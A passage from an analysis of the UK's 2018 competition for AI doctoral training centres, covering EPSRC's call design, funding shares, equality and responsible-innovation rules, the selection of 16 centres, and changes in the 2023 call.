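Vallance's point in June 2025, that other sources had made up for a fall in UKRI's PhD funding, doesn't help much either. Students funded entirely by companies or charities don't count towards a target of "government supported" places, even though it doesn't matter to an AI company looking for staff who paid for a PhD. The fall also makes it less safe to assume that the other routes supported as many AI students in 2025 as in 2015. But AI became a much more popular subject over those ten years, so a larger share of the students UKRI did fund probably worked on it.

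If Hall and Pesenti meant completed doctorates, the centres were much further behind. Only the cohorts of 2019, 2020 and 2021 could have finished four-year PhDs by the end of 2025, so there could be at most 550 graduates (150 + 200 + 200). The first round won't produce the rest of its planned 950 until about 2027.

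## How the call for AI centres was designed and decided

EPSRC opened its main call for centres in January 2018, inviting bids for 90 to 120 centres across engineering and the physical sciences, with up to £492 million available. UKRI then asked EPSRC to add 10 to 20 centres in AI.

That June, EPSRC told bidders it was running the two investments as "one call", according to the slides in its *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* (2018). AI bidders had to meet the main call's conditions, except one about subjects. They had the same deadline for full proposals and the same interview week as other bidders, and filled in the same cost table apart from one row. But AI bidders competed only with each other. No interview panel considered bids from both competitions, and separate meetings decided the results, according to guidance for interviewers released with UKRI's *Freedom of Information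 request* (2019). Ian Diamond, a professor at the University of Aberdeen, was the overall chair for both.

This saved EPSRC from designing a competition from scratch, and AI bids didn't have to compete with bids in chemistry or civil engineering for the same money. But it caused problems for bidders. EPSRC had to change the main call's deadline for full proposals because the AI outlines needed a later round of panels. AI bidders in ecology or the arts also had to follow rules about outside funding that EPSRC had written for subjects linked to large industries.

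### Which subjects counted as AI

The AI call focused on two priority areas. "Enabling Intelligence" was one of the main call's 30 priorities, so it covered AI within EPSRC's own subjects. "Applications and Implications of Artificial Intelligence" was new, and bids that mainly addressed it didn't need to include any engineering or physical science, which was the only exception to the main call's conditions. UK Solar Physics' *UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training to develop UK's skills in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a notice of the call, invited bids from the subjects of all seven research councils on the "development, applications and implications" of AI. By June, EPSRC had simplified this to allow any council's subjects as long as at least half the training was relevant to AI.

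EPSRC set out the new priority's themes in an annex to the call guidance. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) told its own researchers that several of the themes "speak directly to the social sciences". ESRC had seven of the AI studentships starting in October 2018 to award, and it ran a small competition for them under the same priority, announced in *Competition for Studentships in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Each studentship project had to be at least half social science, whereas the centres had to be at least half AI.

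The wide range of subjects fitted the evidence that the UK needed economists and linguists who understood AI, as well as computer scientists. It also let the medical and environmental councils train people who knew both the methods and the data. But a centre could spend up to half its training on other subjects and still count as an AI centre, so companies might have found fewer machine learning specialists to hire than there were training places.

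### Who paid for the students

Each centre had to train at least 50 students, in five yearly cohorts of about ten or more. UKRI would fund the equivalent of at most 40 studentships. At least 20% of the studentship costs had to come from other sources in cash, including the full stipends and fees of ten students. If a company withdrew, the university had to cover the minimum itself.

The cost table in EPSRC (2018), the main call's guidance for full proposals, gives a minimum stipend of £59,108 and minimum fees of £17,040 per student over four years. Research costs were extra, and EPSRC set no amount for them. Assuming £10,000 per student, each studentship cost £86,148:

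| | Centre with 50 students | Centre with 60 students |
|---|---|---|
| Total studentship costs | £4,307,400 | £5,168,880 |
| Most that UKRI would pay | £3,445,920 | £3,445,920 |
| Least that others had to pay | £861,480 | £1,722,960 |
| Others' share | 20% | 33% |

So the 20% was only the minimum for the smallest permitted centre. A centre that had claimed its 40 studentships from UKRI had to find the whole cost of every student beyond the fiftieth. This encouraged universities to look for partners, but it favoured subjects with rich partners and universities that could afford to guarantee the money.

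EPSRC tried to stop panels from treating a large cash contribution as proof of demand. It asked partners involved in at least ten bids to sort them into up to three priority tiers, and it told the panel which tier a bid was in. A company's modest contribution to its favourite centre could then count for more than the amount alone would suggest. Some partners put all their bids in the same tier, so panels learned very little from their rankings.

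One of Hall and Pesenti's main proposals for finding candidates was to open PhD funding to overseas students, but EPSRC let universities give no more than 10% of each year's new studentships to people who didn't meet UKRI's residency rules. Universities also could not charge those students the difference between home and overseas fees.

### Responsible innovation and equality

Every centre had to train its students in responsible innovation, which means considering during a project how the research could affect people and the environment. EPSRC suggested, for example, that students ask how a new robot could affect jobs, or whether a new algorithm would need a great deal of power. If a bid left out this training, staff would reject it before reviewers saw it.

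That made responsible innovation a condition of entry, but bidders had little to gain from doing more than the minimum. EPSRC did not specify a number of hours and asked only for a "proportionate" amount. None of the six criteria for judging full proposals named responsible innovation.

Equality had more weight in the competition because it was one of the six criteria. Each bid needed a two-page plan for recruiting and supporting a wider range of students and staff, with measures of progress that EPSRC would check every year. EPSRC told bidders it was looking for "improvement, not ultimate fixes" and let each centre choose its own measures. This was sensible because a music centre and an electronics centre may have different problems, but it also made the centres harder to compare. EPSRC set no overall target for the women and ethnic minority students the Lords committee wanted to attract.

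### More places, or a reason to train together

Hall and Pesenti had asked for more PhD places, but EPSRC required bidders to show why their students needed to train as a cohort. It told them that a need for more students was not enough to justify a centre, and that there were "other mechanisms where student volume is sole need".

These aims are partly compatible. UKRI had fixed the planned number of students before any university bid, so the panels were only choosing who would train them, though they also had to consider whether employers could absorb the graduates. But the condition did affect which universities could win. A department with spare supervisors that turned away good applicants every year would have had a strong case for funding under the review's argument, yet it would have lost to one with fewer applicants and a better plan for teaching them together. A centre also needed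 around 20 to 40 supervisors, which ruled out most small departments unless they joined a larger bid.

The case for cohorts is strongest when students come from different subjects. The University of Glasgow's centre on socially intelligent agents (AI systems that interact with people) combines computing with psychology, and few students arrive knowing both. The university explained in *New funding for AI doctoral training centre* that students would share courses from the first day and "learn from each other". The case is weaker for students who would all have joined the same large machine learning group anyway.

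Cohort training also costs money. The Glasgow centre received a £4.9 million grant to train 50 students, according to the University of Glasgow's *UKRI CDT AI Award*. That is about £1.45 million more than UKRI's maximum for studentships in the example above, enough to fund another 17 students at the example's rates. Some of the difference probably covered inflation and stipends or research costs above the minimum, but the rest paid for managers, shared courses and setting up the centre.

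It is hard to judge from EPSRC's earlier centres whether the training was worth 17 students. A mid-term review praised them as "setting the gold standard for cohort-based doctoral training in the UK". But Physics World's *Dismay as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme* reported that nearly two-thirds of the centres scored below the top mark of 4, and 19 received the bottom mark of 1, according to scores EPSRC released after a freedom of information request. A 3 still meant "good/satisfactory", so most centres were not failing. More importantly, the scores can't show whether the centres' students did better than similar students funded in other ways.

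The councils could also have funded AI PhDs through existing doctoral programmes, as ESRC did with seven studentships. ESRC reserved money for AI and ran a competition among its doctoral partnerships and centres, and its students could start a year earlier. A larger scheme of this kind would have produced more AI PhDs sooner, but it would have done less for students who needed to learn a second subject and given universities less reason to build new courses or find partners. Training students in cohorts was a reasonable choice because UKRI wanted AI in every council's subjects, but the review's evidence of a shortage didn't require it.

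### Seven weeks to write an outline

EPSRC gave universities 51 days, from 5 February to 28 March, to submit outline bids, nearly as long as the 55 days it gave main-call bidders. The outlines were short, with a case of about four pages. When Bournemouth University's *Funding opportunity UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence call* (2018) told staff about the competition on 8 February, there was no date yet for full proposals.

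EPSRC hurried because it wanted students in place for 2019/20, which meant fitting two rounds of assessment into 2018 and still leaving universities time to recruit. The call encouraged new partnerships between subjects but gave people very little time to form them. The Science and Technology Facilities Council held two events to help bidders build consortia and meet companies, the second of them in London on 9 March, 19 days before the deadline.

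Funding was also uncertain. The call notice described it as "subject to budget confirmation", although EPSRC attached the same caveat to its main call. The Sector Deal's £100 million came only about two and a half weeks before the panels met to consider the outlines.

The short deadline may have affected who won. UKRI's *2018 CDT Exercise*, which lists the funded centres, names a partner institution for only three of the 16 AI centres, compared with 41 of the 75 from the main call. Four extra days can't explain a gap that large. The main call was open to existing centres, so many of those bidders probably had partnerships from earlier rounds, while most AI bidders were starting from nothing. AI departments may also have had less need of partners, because a large one could supply enough supervisors by itself.

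### From 37 bids to 16 centres

The outline panels met in the week of 14 May and invited 37 AI bids to the full stage. Universities then had until 31 July to write a 15-page case, an equality plan and a detailed budget. EPSRC sent the proposals to outside reviewers, and bidders could reply to the reviews before their interviews in November.

Each team had a 45-minute interview and could not give a presentation. For the main call, EPSRC gave up to 20 points each for the quality of the training and its national importance, and up to 10 each for partnerships, equality, management and value for money. The AI panels probably used the same scale, because EPSRC had fully integrated the two assessments. On that scale, a bid that offered more students for the same money could gain at most 10 of the 80 points under value for money.

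High marks did not guarantee funding. One main-call panel placed five bids in the second-highest band, judging them equally good, but EPSRC funded only one. The funders also considered the balance of subjects, and could do the same for AI.

EPSRC received all 37 AI proposals and held four panels to interview the teams. UKRI funded 16 (43%), a slightly higher share than the main call's 38% (75 of 198). The government announced the AI centres on 21 February 2019, later than EPSRC had planned and about seven months before the first students arrived. Hall told Times Higher Education that the announcements, which also covered master's places and fellowships, followed her recommendations well.

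The centres fall roughly into five groups by subject:

| Subject | Centres |
|---|---|
| Health and medicine | UCL, Imperial, Leeds, Edinburgh |
| Environment | Exeter, Cambridge |
| Other fields using AI | Queen Mary (music), Southampton (nano-electronics), Swansea (advanced computing) |
| Language and interaction with people | Edinburgh (language), Sheffield (speech), Glasgow (social agents), Bristol (interactive AI) |
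| Foundations and trustworthiness | UCL (foundations), Bath (accountability), King's with Imperial (safety and trust) |

Because UKRI funded 16 centres, the planned number of students depended more on outside money. UKRI would have needed 19 centres to reach 950 starts if each took the minimum of 50 students. With 16 centres, the average had to be about 59 students per centre, and Glasgow planned for only 50. If every centre kept to the limit of 40 UKRI studentships, UKRI paid for the equivalent of 640 students and other funders had to pay for about 310.

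They could afford to, because at the example's rates 310 studentships cost about £27 million, roughly a quarter of the £101 million that partners and universities contributed between them. Much of the rest was probably not cash, since the University of Bath (2019) described the partners' £78 million as "cash or in-kind contributions". According to UKRI, the centres had more than 300 partner organisations, including the NHS, AstraZeneca and Google.

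### What happened to "implications"

Bath's centre on accountable, responsible and transparent AI is the closest match to the new priority. The university said its students would learn about the "applications and implications of AI". It planned to recruit at least 60 students, from social science and policy as well as AI and engineering, and its partners included Rolls-Royce, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Church of England. Universities tend to repeat a funder's language, but this mix of students and partners would have been hard to fit into EPSRC's usual subjects.

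King's College London and Imperial took a more technical approach. In King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), "safe" means that developers can give some assurance about how a system will behave, and "trusted" means that people can have confidence in its decisions. The students work on symbolic AI, in which a system reasons with explicit statements that people can read. According to the Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *PhD programme*, researchers can check an explicit model and guarantee that solutions based on it are correct. Most machine learning systems have no such model, so these guarantees are hard to extend to them. Students also study the ethical, social and legal implications of AI, but their research could have fitted under "Enabling Intelligence".

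Cambridge's centre on environmental risks, whose partner is the British Antarctic Survey, and the four health centres are examples of the "applications" half. Judging by their titles, at least eight of the 16 centres apply AI to a particular field, and only Bath's and King's are mainly about whether people can rely on it. The new priority brought in other subjects, as UKRI intended, but far more to apply AI than to examine it critically.

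### The rules in 2023

UKRI ran a second competition for AI centres in 2022–23. It kept the five cohorts, the four-year PhDs and the requirement to show why students should train together, but changed much of the rest:

| | 2018 call | 2023 call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write an outline | 51 days | 86 days |
| Priority areas | 2 | 7 |
| Minimum number of students | 50 | 50, with exceptions |
| Minimum outside share of studentship costs | 20% | None |
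| Bids invited to the full stage | 37 | 32 |
| Written reviews before interview | Yes | No |
| Criteria for full proposals | Six, two with double weight | Five, equally weighted |

UKRI dropped the minimum for outside funding, an engineering rule, because potential partners varied too much between subjects for it to suit all seven councils. But the Treasury still expected "significant leverage", so bidders without partners remained at a disadvantage. UKRI also limited each university to leading two bids.

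After the outline stage, UKRI (2023) put clearer emphasis on the need for more students, advising bidders to explain why the country needed 50 or more in their area, with evidence where possible, and why a centre was the right way to train them. Responsible innovation also counted for more. It was now part of the student training criterion, and each bid needed a one-page plan for teaching responsible AI.

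"Responsible and trustworthy AI" became its own priority area, so a centre like Bath's no longer had to share an area with every possible use of AI. UKRI sent bids on the mathematical and computational foundations of AI to EPSRC's separate call unless they had a clear application in one of the seven areas. UCL's centre on foundational AI, one of the original 16, would probably have had to apply to that call.
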